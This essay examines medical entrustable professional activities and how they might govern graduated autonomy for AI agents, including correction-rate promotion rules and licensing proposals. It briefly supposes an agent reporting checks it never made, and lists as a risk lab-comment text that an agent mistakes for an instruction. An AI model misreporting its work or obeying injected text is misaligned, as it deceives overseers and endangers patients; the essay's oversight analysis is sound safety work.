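# Entrustable professional activities as a model for graduated AI agent autonomy

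## How medical trainees are entrusted with clinical tasks

An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of clinical work, such as managing patients with cataract, that a training programme can entrust to a trainee once they have shown they can do it unsupervised. Trainees earn independence task by task, so the same person may do one task alone and another under close supervision. Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed the idea in 2005. Medical schools and specialty training programmes in several countries now use EPAs, and other health professions, including nursing, pharmacy and veterinary medicine, have begun to adopt them. Since 2024, ten Cate and others have proposed using EPAs to decide what AI systems may do and under what oversight.

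### Describing the work instead of the person

Ten Cate's proposal addressed a practical problem in competency-based medical education, a movement that aims to guarantee a minimum standard in every graduate. Educators in the movement first tried to ensure this by assessing trainees on long lists of competencies, meaning knowledge, skills and attitudes. The resulting scores describe a person, but a supervisor going home for the night needs to know whether a particular resident (a doctor in specialty training) can admit patients alone until morning. The supervisor cannot judge this from a good mark for communication and a middling one for medical knowledge. A medical licence determines who may work unsupervised, but it covers so much work that no educator can oversee all of it.

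Entrustable professional activities (EPAs) divide the work covered by a medical licence into units small enough to observe and certify. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines an EPA as "a unit of professional practice that can be fully entrusted to a trainee" once the trainee has shown the necessary competence. The unit may be a single task or a group of tasks, such as running an inpatient service. It must contribute to patient care, which rules out presenting a paper in a classroom, and its result must be used without a second check. A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and records it performs a very small EPA if nobody repeats the measurement, but a medical student who ranks the possible diagnoses after seeing a patient does not perform one if a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it.

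An EPA is an item in a job description, whereas a competency is something a person possesses. Ten Cate and Taylor concede that educators keep confusing the two, and they give the example of surgeons who list "cholecystectomy", the removal of a gallbladder, as a competency. The operation is a task that requires manual skill, judgement and perhaps also the interpersonal skill to discuss with the patient whether surgery is needed. Most EPAs require several competencies, and the combination varies. Performing appendectomies requires medical expertise, communication and collaboration. Requesting organ donation requires communication, leadership, health advocacy and professionalism, while medical expertise is useful but not necessary.

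A milestone marks a stage in a trainee's development of a competency, so it also describes the person. Since 2013, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programmes in the United States, has required them to report Milestone ratings for every trainee.

### One trainee, five levels

An entrustment decision fixes how much supervision a trainee will have on a given EPA from then on. The framework has five supervision levels:

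1. The trainee may be present and observe.
2. The trainee does the activity with a supervisor in the room, ready to step in.
3. The trainee does it with no supervisor in the room but with one quickly available.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

Progress differs by activity. Ten Cate and Taylor print a sample portfolio for a "trainee Jones", with two entries a year over four years of residency:

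| Activity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| c | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

At the start of the third year Jones is teaching juniors activity c and still needs a supervisor in the room for activity b.

The portfolio doesn't name the activities, so suppose that activity a is managing patients with cataract, the worked example ten Cate and Taylor use. For the first six months, Jones watches and has a written description of the activity to consult. The description has eight parts. The first is the title, which refers to patients in the plural because permission will cover all such patients, not just the next one. The second specifies what the job includes and its limits; a programme could, for instance, exclude eyes that have had earlier surgery. The third lists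 what can go wrong: a rupture of the capsule around the lens during the operation, a detached retina or an infection inside the eye afterwards, the patient's anxiety, and wasted money. Ten Cate and Taylor added this part to an older seven-part template. They argue that assessors tend to consider how a refusal would affect the trainee and forget the trainee's future patients, so a struggling trainee moves up by default when nobody has enough evidence to refuse. The fourth part names the most important competencies.

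In the second half of the year Jones starts to treat patients with the supervisor in the room, and stays at that level for eighteen months. When this period ends depends on the fifth and sixth parts of the description, which set out the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience Jones needs and the evidence that will count. Ten Cate and Taylor give no general number of observations. At Utrecht's medical school, most of the smaller EPAs in the clerkships require two recent satisfactory brief observations and two recent satisfactory discussions. In these discussions the supervisor asks whether the student knows what to do, has the background knowledge, is aware of the risks, and has a plan for an unusual patient or a complication. Counting procedures can mislead. Gastroenterology fellows customarily needed 140 supervised colonoscopies before working independently, but one study found that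 every fellow reached a 90 percent success rate only after 500. Ten Cate and Taylor also warn against turning the numbers into an algorithm, which they had seen damage both learning and entrustment decisions.

In the third year, Jones moves to level 3, with help nearby, and six months later to level 4. By the end of the fourth year, Jones supervises others. The seventh part of the description gives the programme's expected timing for each step, and a trainee who is ahead of that schedule may ask for promotion.

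The eighth part is an expiry date. Surgical programme directors report a marked loss of skill in residents who come back from a research fellowship, which usually lasts one to three years. If Jones's permission lapsed during an absence that long, Jones could drop cataract care or work under supervision until trusted again. The training programme can set the date, but only a regulator could enforce it after graduation.

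### Who decides, and on what grounds

Supervisors make ad hoc entrustment decisions throughout the day. For example, a supervisor may tell a resident to admit a patient and say they can review the case in the morning if the patient is stable. The supervisor quickly assesses the trainee, the risk and the urgency, and the decision applies only to that case. A summative decision, by contrast, gives the trainee ongoing permission, such as "from now on you may always see these patients on your own". Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, compare it to a licence to practise restricted to one entrustable professional activity (EPA). A team or committee normally makes summative decisions using many data points, including the record of earlier ad hoc decisions.

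In *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training*, Berberat, Rotthoff and colleagues (2019) show how this could work in an ordinary hospital. They designed a logbook for German medical students in their final year, with seven EPAs in surgery, six in internal medicine and five in general practice. At regular intervals, such as every four weeks, the responsible team discusses each student's supervision level, drawing on what doctors and nurses have seen. The team then records the decision and explains it to the student.

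It is less certain that the next supervisor will rely on such a record. *Clinical supervisors' experience of a first-time application of entrustable professional activities*, a study of a Swedish pilot, describes one supervisor who felt more secure giving a student a little more independence after colleagues had rated that student. Another would never let an unfamiliar student talk to a patient alone, whatever level the form showed.

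Researchers sort the influences on an ad hoc decision into five groups:

- the trainee, including competence, honesty and self-confidence;
- the supervisor, including experience, general readiness to trust, and memories of trainees whose mistakes hurt someone;
- the situation, including staffing, time of day and legal constraints;
- the task, including its complexity and urgency;
- the relationship between trainee and supervisor, above all how long they have worked together.

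A summative decision should depend as far as possible only on the trainee, which is the main reason for giving it to a committee.

In 2008, Tara Kennedy and colleagues proposed four qualities that matter when deciding whether to trust a trainee with a task: competence, conscientiousness, truthfulness, and a sense of one's own limits. A later list, used by ten Cate and Taylor, has five. Capability is the ability to do the specific task in varied circumstances. Reliability is consistent and conscientious behaviour. Integrity covers truthfulness and acting in the patient's interest (the version for AI systems lists benevolence separately, beside ability and integrity). Humility means knowing one's limits and asking for help. Agency, which was not on the 2008 list, is a readiness to act when something needs doing, even outside one's strict duties. Kleijer and colleagues point out that humility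 and agency can conflict, and a trainee has to learn which one the situation requires. Examinations reveal little about most of these qualities, but a supervisor can cross-check what a trainee reports about a patient, or review a night shift to see when the trainee did and didn't call for help.

An entrustment decision is a prediction about how a trainee will care for future patients, whereas an ordinary assessment records what the assessor saw. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend that forms make the prediction explicit with wording such as "I suggest this trainee is ready for supervision at level x", but not all forms do this. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* describes a scale used in Australia and New Zealand for rating how much supervision the trainee requires for "THIS case". Some supervisors considered complications that had not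 occurred but might another time, which the trainees had not thought of when rating themselves.

Entrustment carries risk because the supervisor's prediction can be wrong. Trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to a person one cannot fully monitor. A supervisor could remove most of the risk by always staying in the room, but the trainee would then carry full responsibility for the first time after graduation, with no teacher to call. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (2016) describes how withholding trust too long hampers the trainee's development and granting it carelessly endangers patients.

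### What happens on the wards

Bryant, Puligandla and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility*, asked the directors of 142 pathology residencies in the United States how much independence their senior residents reach on 51 common tasks. They analysed answers from 32 programmes. Their levels were the ACGME's three instead of ten Cate's five: direct supervision, indirect supervision with a supervisor immediately available, and oversight, where the supervisor reviews the work after the resident has delivered the care. Each task received a score,

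score = (O + I/2) / (O + I + D),

where O, I and D are the numbers of programmes whose residents get as far as oversight, indirect and direct supervision. A score of 1 would mean that residents reach oversight everywhere.

Drafting a diagnosis and dissecting complex specimens each scored 0.97. Interpreting a frozen section, which a surgeon waits for during an operation, scored 0.53. Signing out a case, which means issuing the final report, scored 0.21, and no programme allowed residents to do it under oversight. A score of 0.21 with O at zero implies that about four in ten of the programmes offering the task permitted it with indirect supervision. Twenty-four programmes cited hospital privileges or billing rules as barriers to signing out, and directors seldom said that residents were not entrustable. For every task except final reports in anatomic pathology, residents in at least one programme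 routinely reached oversight. The survey is limited because fewer than a quarter of programmes gave usable answers and directors were recalling practice outside their own specialty. Even so, it suggests that a trainee's level on a task can depend heavily on which hospital the trainee joined and what its billing office permits.

*A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* (Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich, 2021) found the same looseness between individual supervisors and trainees, with the amount of supervision not tracking the attending's opinion of the resident. The researchers followed ten pairs of attending physicians and senior residents on internal medicine wards in British Columbia. They watched each pair for up to seven hours on each of two days, interviewed both members, and identified 37 incidents in which the attending stepped in or might have. One attending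 took over or helped out five times because of a rare condition, a coming weekend with few services, and the resident's absence for teaching, but still described the resident as "a very strong clinician". Another attending thought less of a resident after learning that the resident had delayed important care overnight, but did not change how they supervised.

This casts doubt on the many assessment forms that use supervisors' reports of how much they had to do as a measure of the trainee. The sample was small, and the volunteers were probably stronger than average. But the researchers chose attendings with a reputation for adjusting supervision to the trainee, so a strong link should have shown up here. The finding is less directly relevant to ratings of what level a trainee is ready for next, which Gilchrist and colleagues leave to later research.

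In *Rethinking assessment for practice readiness*, Bakhtiar, Lim and colleagues (2026) sent mystery shoppers to 57 third-year pharmacy students on placement in Malaysian community pharmacies. The shoppers acted out cases that the students had met in a university examination within the previous twelve weeks, and the supervising pharmacists did not intervene. The median score was 91.67 percent in the examination but 0 with the shoppers, and only 22 students scored above 0 with them. Yet supervisors' logbooks put about half the students at level 3 for assessing patients' symptoms. Bakhtiar and colleagues conclude that supervisors had been rating the corrected result of work they did jointly with students.

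That reading is plausible, but two features of the study weaken it. First, scoring was close to all-or-nothing, so missing one safety step, such as asking about allergies, could reduce the score for a whole encounter to zero. Second, the shoppers tested students working alone, which a rating of level 3 or 4 did not permit. The study's key defines level 3 as performing with occasional direct supervision and level 4 as having a supervisor quickly available on request, although level 3 is given the level 4 definition in the discussion section. The collapse in scores is better evidence of how much the supervisors were contributing than of mistakes in their ratings.

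Kleijer and colleagues report that in large data sets of workplace assessments, differences between raters often explain more of the variation in scores than differences between trainees, and that training the raters reduces this only somewhat. They argue that some of the disagreement is legitimate, because experienced clinicians notice different things and an uneasy gut feeling can be informative, and that this legitimate disagreement should be separated from prejudice and hearsay. Hearsay may bias ratings less than one would expect. In an experiment at five Canadian sites, described in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, 57 physicians rated videos of a resident after receiving a favourable report, an unfavourable one or none. The reports had no overall effect on entrustment ratings, but with 19 raters in each group, the experiment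 could have missed a modest effect.

*Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on the direct observation of clinical skills, says entrustment scales may still well be more reliable than older scales running from "poor" to "excellent", because they are based on a decision supervisors already make. It considers the question unsettled.

### Evidence on patient safety

Patient safety is a large part of the argument for EPAs, but there is little direct evidence that EPAs improve it. Berberat and colleagues noted in 2019 that very few case studies had examined the effects of introducing EPAs. In *Patient safety during final-year clerkships*, Czeskleba, Holzhausen and Peters (2019) asked eleven supervising physicians in focus groups what endangered patients during clerkships and whether EPAs might help. The answers are informed opinions about a possible benefit, and the study did not count errors before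 and after EPAs were introduced.

Larger studies exist for Milestone ratings, which are a different instrument. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that senior trainees' ratings for professionalism and communication were associated with their patients' survey responses in the first year after training, on every question about the physician's behaviour and communication. The link to clinical results is less clear, as an earlier study of general surgeons found no association between composite ratings six months before graduation and later complications. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (2024) adds that programme directors and trainees still worry about the cost and burden of the ratings, given the limited evidence that they improve training.

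## What it means to entrust a task to an AI system

A medical school that buys software to screen applications must decide how far to rely on it, often without knowing how accurate it is, what material it draws on or what biases it has. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (online November 2024, print March 2025), Gin, O’Sullivan, ten Cate and four colleagues treat this as an entrustment decision. Their article, which concerns the education of health professionals, assesses a tool for one task at a time, so a school might let a program comment on the quality of teachers' feedback but not handle applications.

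### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Gin and colleagues judge an AI tool by its ability (whether it can perform the task accurately), integrity (whether it is transparent and honest), and benevolence (whether it aligns with ethical principles). They also propose an entrustment scale designed for AI.

The grounds for trust come from a general account that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) explains why benevolence is one of them. An investor who buys shares in a company they judge competent and honest is still only making a bet, because trust also requires believing that the other party means well. For a trainee, meaning well is putting the patient's care ahead of their own learning.

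Ability is the easiest ground to test in software, because an evaluator can run the tool on cases with known answers. The choice of cases matters, though, because a model that passes examination questions may still fail on local protocols or an incomplete patient history. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) also points out that a system with acceptable average accuracy is dangerous if its worst errors fall on high-risk patients.

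To assess integrity, an evaluator can check whether the sources a tool cites exist and support its statements, whether its stated confidence matches its error rate, and whether its account of what it did matches the log. Zabolotnii and colleagues treat clinical AI as a measuring instrument and borrow the idea of traceability, by which a clinician should be able to follow a recommendation back to the data behind it. Some of the evidence concerns the manufacturer, such as whether it discloses the tool's training data.

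Benevolence is harder to assess. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* notes that technical systems may lack intentions, which honesty and benevolence seem to presuppose. If benevolence is defined as alignment with ethical principles, however, a school can assess a system's conduct. It could test whether a screening tool ranks equally qualified applicants differently by background, or whether a tutoring tool steers students towards its seller's other products. It could also look at the seller's incentives, since Gin and colleagues worry that commercial motives will shape how AI enters education.

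But an actuary could also use a record of good conduct to estimate risk. According to Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues' account, a school that relies on an AI system's record is closer to making a well-informed bet than to trusting the system. That may be enough for many tasks, but the school lacks a reason to expect good conduct in untested situations, which a supervisor gets from knowing that a resident cares about patients.

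The three grounds also do not list humility separately, though Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues call it a defining feature of a trustworthy trainee. Supervisors can step in, but they depend on the trainee to know when to call them. So does anyone supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions such as sending a message. People who work with such systems seem to want this quality measured. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study based on 20 interviews about AI agents in healthcare, found interest in whether systems communicate uncertainty and pass cases to a person at the right time. An evaluator could count humility under ability or integrity, but it is easy to miss when the test cases all have clear answers.

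*SCALES-AI*, a framework for emergency medicine education, adds equity to the three grounds and uses all four to rate each pairing of tool and task from 0, "not appropriate", to 5, "full autonomy for low-stakes tasks". The rating determines how closely people supervise the tool and how often they audit it. Raters score independently before agreeing on a level, and each school can use a template to measure how far their scores differed. Given how much supervisors disagree about trainees, schools would need that measurement before relying on the scores. Unlike the medical scale, *SCALES-AI* limits its top level to low-stakes tasks, while a trainee at level 4 may be performing eye surgery unsupervised.

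### Delegating a function

The word "entrustable" can obscure what a school is deciding. In *When I say … entrustability*, ten Cate (2019) recalls coining the word to describe an activity suitable for entrustment decisions, and objects to its use for other things. By that definition, "entrustable AI" is a mistake. A school considering an AI tool for screening applications is deciding whether screening is entrustable and whether the tool is trustworthy enough to do it.

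Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, build on the 2024 proposal but start with the work to be delegated, asking which educational functions a school may hand to AI and under what conditions. Their six levels are based on the harm an unreviewed error would do to a student's progress, the fairness of an assessment or a patient.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Main condition |
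|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Deciding admissions, grades or progression without review | Excluded |
| 1 | Clerical assistant | Formatting, translating, drafting low-stakes material | A person reviews the output |
| 2 | Learning aid | Explaining a concept, setting practice quizzes | Learners verify the answers |
| 3 | Simulator or coach | Playing a patient in a practice interview | Faculty define the scenario and review outputs |
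| 4 | Co-designer | Drafting cases and marking rubrics | Experts validate the material and check for bias |
| 5 | Decision support | Summarising a student's record for a committee | Local validation, an audit trail and a right of appeal |

Patil's levels resemble ten Cate's, but they rank kinds of task by how much damage a mistake could do. On ten Cate's scale, trainee Jones rose from level 1 to level 5 in cataract care by doing the same activity with less and less supervision. A translation program stays at Patil's level 1 even with a faultless record, because a mistake in a translated handout would still do little damage.

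Autonomy also does not rise steadily with the level number. Patil and colleagues sort functions in a second way, on a grid of stakes against autonomy. The simulated patient, a level 3 function, has low stakes but high autonomy, because it talks to the student with no teacher present. Drafting a rubric, at level 4, has high stakes and low autonomy. Level 0 is outside the sequence and contains some of the most consequential decisions, so a committee could badly misread the scheme if it assumed that 0 was the safe end.

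Most of the functions would also fail ten Cate and Taylor's test for an EPA, because a person checks the AI's output before relying on it. Patil and colleagues offer a guide to which work needs which safeguards, but a school would still have to decide how much checking a particular tool needs for each function.

They distinguish trusting the AI with a function from trusting the learner who uses it. An AI tool neither learns from a supervisor's corrections nor is accountable for the outcome, so the six levels apply only to the AI, and existing competency frameworks still apply to the learner. For example, a student might work in a clinic where software listens to the consultation and drafts an accurate note. The school then has grounds to trust the software, but the note is little evidence of the student's ability, because the student may never have practised turning a patient's story into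 an assessment and a plan. *AI-PACE*, a framework for teaching AI in medical schools, adds that clinicians should assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, and that educators must decide whether a trainee has enough clinical judgement to do so.

### Entrustment and autonomy levels

Researchers who study AI agents developed their own autonomy scales, largely apart from medical education. Each step on a scale is an autonomy level, but different scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, sorts the scales by whether they describe the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

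Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, use the user's role. They imagine one agent preparing a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and vary what the user does:

1. As an operator, the user plans and runs the work, and the agent summarises a document or suggests code on request.
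2. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions about direction and can ask for changes, but the agent does the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs consent for a consequential action.
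5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and switch the agent off.

The model, its tools and its environment stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple calculations.

Other researchers define autonomy as capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete alone above a set success rate. This is useful evidence of ability, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should let the agent do the task alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) addresses that question with a five-level scale of "allowed autonomy". At the third level, people supervise the agent and can interrupt it or undo its actions. At higher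 levels, safety depends increasingly on policies people wrote beforehand.

Feng's user roles resemble supervision levels, since both describe what the human is doing, but they are assigned differently. A developer can choose "approver" when designing the product, for convenience or cost, whereas a clinical team assigns level 3 because of what it has seen a trainee do. Trainees are also expected to advance, and one who never left level 2 would fail to qualify, but an agent that always works as a collaborator may be exactly what its users need. A doctor at level 4 can still telephone a colleague, while an observer has no means of answering the agent.

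Feng and colleagues also propose certificates, which would bring their scheme nearer to entrustment. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A change in any of these could invalidate the certificate. But the certificate would show only that the agent involves its user at least as much as promised. An agent certified as a collaborator could still give poor advice about cataracts. The proposed test also makes autonomy harder to distinguish from capability. Evaluators would increase the user's help until the agent succeeded and then assign a level based on how much help it needed, so a weak agent could get the same level as a strong one designed to consult its user.

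The ladder that Zabolotnii and colleagues propose for clinical AI is closer to the medical pattern, although it does not use EPAs. A system begins by comparing the output of rule-based clinical software with the patient's record and flagging discrepancies. Once it has proved reliable, it may recommend changes and help draft messages to clinicians, who review everything. With convincing evidence that it is safe and stable, it may take a limited direct part in defined uses, under continued supervision. As in residency, a record of good work is required before autonomy is extended. However, a resident who has provided cataract care under supervision for two years goes on to do the same work unsupervised, whereas the system's work changes at each step, from flagging to recommending to acting. Its success at flagging errors is therefore weaker evidence about how it will act on them than the resident's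 record is about unsupervised care.

The ladder also stops below unsupervised practice. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) goes further. At its top level, an agent would run a whole workflow, from checking scan quality to scheduling the follow-up, and call a clinician only for exceptions. The paper reports that no current system fully reaches that level. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* similarly reports, based on interviews, that hospitals rarely allow systems described as "agentic" to act autonomously in clinical settings.

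*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies, most of which evaluated agents as assistants or supervised tools. It recommends specifying autonomy as a property of a task, a setting and a permission structure rather than of a model, because each of the three can change the harm a mistake does while the model stays the same. *CRAB-H* (2026), a certification scheme for healthcare robots and other autonomous systems, gives the example of a machine that inconveniences a patient if it fails while delivering a meal but may injure them if it fails while moving them from bed to wheelchair. To account for the setting, *ClinGuard* (2026) recommends granting autonomy separately for each type of task, version of the care pathway and hospital unit. Permissions limit the effects of an error. For example, an agent that can only draft a prescription cannot send a wrong one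 to the pharmacy. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a bounded permission that people can revoke.

This EPA logic is sound for granting permission, but some evidence concerns the AI model as a whole. If an agent reports checks it never made during one task, its supervisors have reason to doubt it on other tasks, just as a resident caught inventing an examination finding would lose trust across the ward.

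### An invented example: normal test results

Suppose a general practice wants an agent to tell patients that their blood tests are normal. The practice, rules and numbers below are invented. The description follows the medical template, except that evidence about the agent replaces the parts on what a trainee must learn.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Sending patients their normal blood test results |
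| Scope | Blood counts, kidney tests and thyroid tests for adults on routine monitoring. The agent confirms that every value is within the laboratory's range, writes a short message and sends it through the patient portal. |
| Exclusions | Biopsies, genetic tests, HIV tests and tumour markers; patients awaiting an urgent referral; any value that has moved more than 15 percent since the last test. The agent may not advise on symptoms or change prescriptions, and patients' replies go to a nurse. |
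| Risks | A message to the wrong patient; false reassurance; a missed trend; text in a laboratory comment that the agent mistakes for an instruction |
| Evidence | Clinicians' review of the agent's choices on 1,500 past results; trials with swapped identities, missing units and misleading comments; comparison of the agent's log with the portal's |
| Supervision level | Level 2: a nurse approves each message before it goes |
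| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the practice changes the model, its instructions, the laboratory or the record system |

The exclusions matter because a result can be within the normal range and still be a sign of a problem. If a man's haemoglobin falls from 165 to 135 grams per litre, both results are normal on a typical range of 130 to 170, but he may be bleeding internally. Under the 15 percent rule, his result goes to a nurse. False reassurance is harder to exclude. A patient with persistent fatigue may read "your results are normal" as "nothing is wrong" and cancel an appointment, so the message should say that anyone who still has symptoms should come in.

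The review of past results tests ability. Even if the clinicians find no message among the 1,500 that the agent should have withheld, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.2 percent, since three divided by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At 200 messages a week, that rate would mean one bad message every two and a half weeks. Comparing the two logs tests integrity by checking that messages the agent recorded as sent actually arrived. For benevolence, the practice could check that messages serve patients with limited English as well as they serve other patients, and that the wording doesn't discourage appointments to save the practice money. The trials with missing units show whether the agent refers doubtful cases to the nurse, which is the closest thing to humility in this example.

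Sending the results counts as an EPA, even while the nurse approves each message, because the practice could later drop the approval. By contrast, *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) describes an agent for hospital discharge instructions whose specification bars it from signing discharge orders or sending the instructions to the patient. It only prepares drafts for a clinician. The agent may be very useful, but under ten Cate and Taylor's definition, nobody has entrusted it with discharging patients.

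The expiry date for Jones guarded against skills fading during a long absence. For the agent, the date matters less than the list of changes. The discharge agent's specification likewise requires staff to repeat the tests of its limits and its referrals to clinicians after any model upgrade, and a clinician to sign off the result. A change of laboratory belongs on the list even though the agent stays the same, because laboratories use different reference ranges. A thyroid value that was normal under the old range may need a doctor's attention under the new one.

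## When supervision of an AI agent may be reduced, and who decides

In the invented general practice, a nurse approves every message before the agent sends it. If a few months pass without trouble, the practice will want to know whether the nurse can stop checking each one. For a trainee, a committee would decide, based on several supervisors' observations. For AI, published approaches include a formula based on how often people correct the agent, a licence modelled on a doctor's, and a pilot in Utah that relaxes physicians' review of prescription renewals in stages.

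### Promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most explicit rule. They work at a company called Pheo and do not cite EPAs, but they too would have an agent earn autonomy one skill at a time. Scales such as Feng's describe levels of autonomy, whereas Weber and Taneja specify when an agent should move between them. They use four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
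|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Studies how people do the work and produces nothing | Guides the agent's inferences |
| L0, sandbox | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Produces outputs intended for use | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Does the task under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

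Pre-L0 resembles level 1 of the medical scale, L0 and L1 are close to level 2, and L2 is close to level 4. Nothing corresponds to level 3, where a trainee works with help nearby. The nurse would go directly from approving every message to handling exceptions.

An agent moves from observation to L0 as soon as a person authorises it. For later promotions, Weber and Taneja divide the agent's work on a skill into consecutive windows with equal numbers of outputs. They then calculate the correction rate for each window:

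correction rate = outputs the reviewer had to correct / outputs in the window

The agent moves up a tier when four conditions hold:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality scorer, a large enough share of the window's outputs passes it.
4. A person authorises the promotion.

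Demotion needs no authorisation. The system returns the skill to closer supervision when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when the agent's inputs are too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some staff time while a late one may hurt someone.

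Suppose the practice's agent is at L1, each window has 50 messages, and the threshold is 8 percent. The nurse corrects 10 messages in the first window, then 7, 5 and 3, which gives correction rates of 20, 14, 10 and 6 percent. After the fourth window the agent meets the first two conditions, since its 6 percent rate is below both the first window's 20 percent and the 8 percent threshold. If the quality scorer agrees, the practice may promote the agent.

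Suppose the practice delays promoting the agent and the rate stays at 6 percent. The agent still qualifies after the fifth and sixth windows, when its rate is compared with 14 and 10 percent. After the seventh, its rate is compared with the fourth window's 6 percent, so the agent no longer counts as improving and becomes ineligible even though it has not got worse. An agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its rate could not fall below zero. The practice could fix the rule by waiving the first condition for any agent that has stayed well under the threshold for several windows.

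Another problem is that an agent can do well in a small window by luck. An agent with a true correction rate of 12 percent would record 8 percent or less in about a quarter of 50-message windows. The formula also gives every correction the same weight, whether the nurse fixed a clumsy sentence or stopped a message from going to the wrong patient.

### When the reviewer stops looking

A low correction rate can also come from a careless reviewer. People who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop checking it carefully, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. Suppose the agent gets 20 percent of its messages wrong in every window. The nurse catches all the errors at first, then 70 percent of them, then half, then 30 percent. The recorded correction rates are again 20, 14, 10 and 6 percent, and the agent qualifies for promotion because the nurse is checking less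 carefully.

Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness and recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors among the outputs to see whether the reviewer notices them. If the nurse caught three planted errors in ten, the practice could divide the recorded 6 percent by 0.3 and estimate a true error rate of 20 percent. For that estimate to hold, the planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's own. But the promotion formula has no term for the reviewer's attention, so each organisation would have to decide how many planted errors a reviewer must catch before the correction rate counts as evidence.

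Automatic demotion depends partly on the same reviewer. At L2 the nurse checks only exceptions, and a wrong message that nobody notices does not raise the correction rate. The demotion rule would work only if the practice kept checking a random sample of messages.

Even an attentive reviewer has only one person's standards. Weber and Taneja want the agent to absorb the methods of a particular professional, who will rarely correct an agent for copying their own bad habits. The committee gives trainees some protection against this. The authorisation step at least leaves room for judgement.

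The pilot in *The Digital Apprentice* tested the quality of a language model's answers, but did not test promotion or demotion. Weber and Taneja ran 40 to 60 prompts under each condition, and a second model scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical and stayed within safe limits. The mean score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they converted a body of professional material into explicit guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 when they changed how answers were generated. They report no confidence intervals and did not check the scores against human judgements. The results suggest that such a system can detect and correct a drop in quality, as scored by another model. Nobody yet knows whether agents promoted under the formula would make few mistakes.

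### Licensing AI like a clinician

The Digital Apprentice leaves promotion to the organisation using the agent. Two groups of health policy researchers would give much of the decision to public bodies. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra made the first proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they argue that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses medical software through a process designed for narrow tools with a single manufacturer. A generative AI product, by contrast, can do many things and may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins.

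Under one proposal for licensing medical AI, a system would first pass "AI national board examinations", technical tests of defined competencies. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited health system. The licence would list the functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which functions to allow locally, and could withdraw permission or switch the system off if its results were poor. The developer would retest the system every year with updated tests. A licensing board could put a system on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models.

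The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when a system had a restricted licence or performed riskier functions. Liability would shift to the developer as the system gained autonomy, which would give developers a reason not to seek autonomy before they had good evidence.

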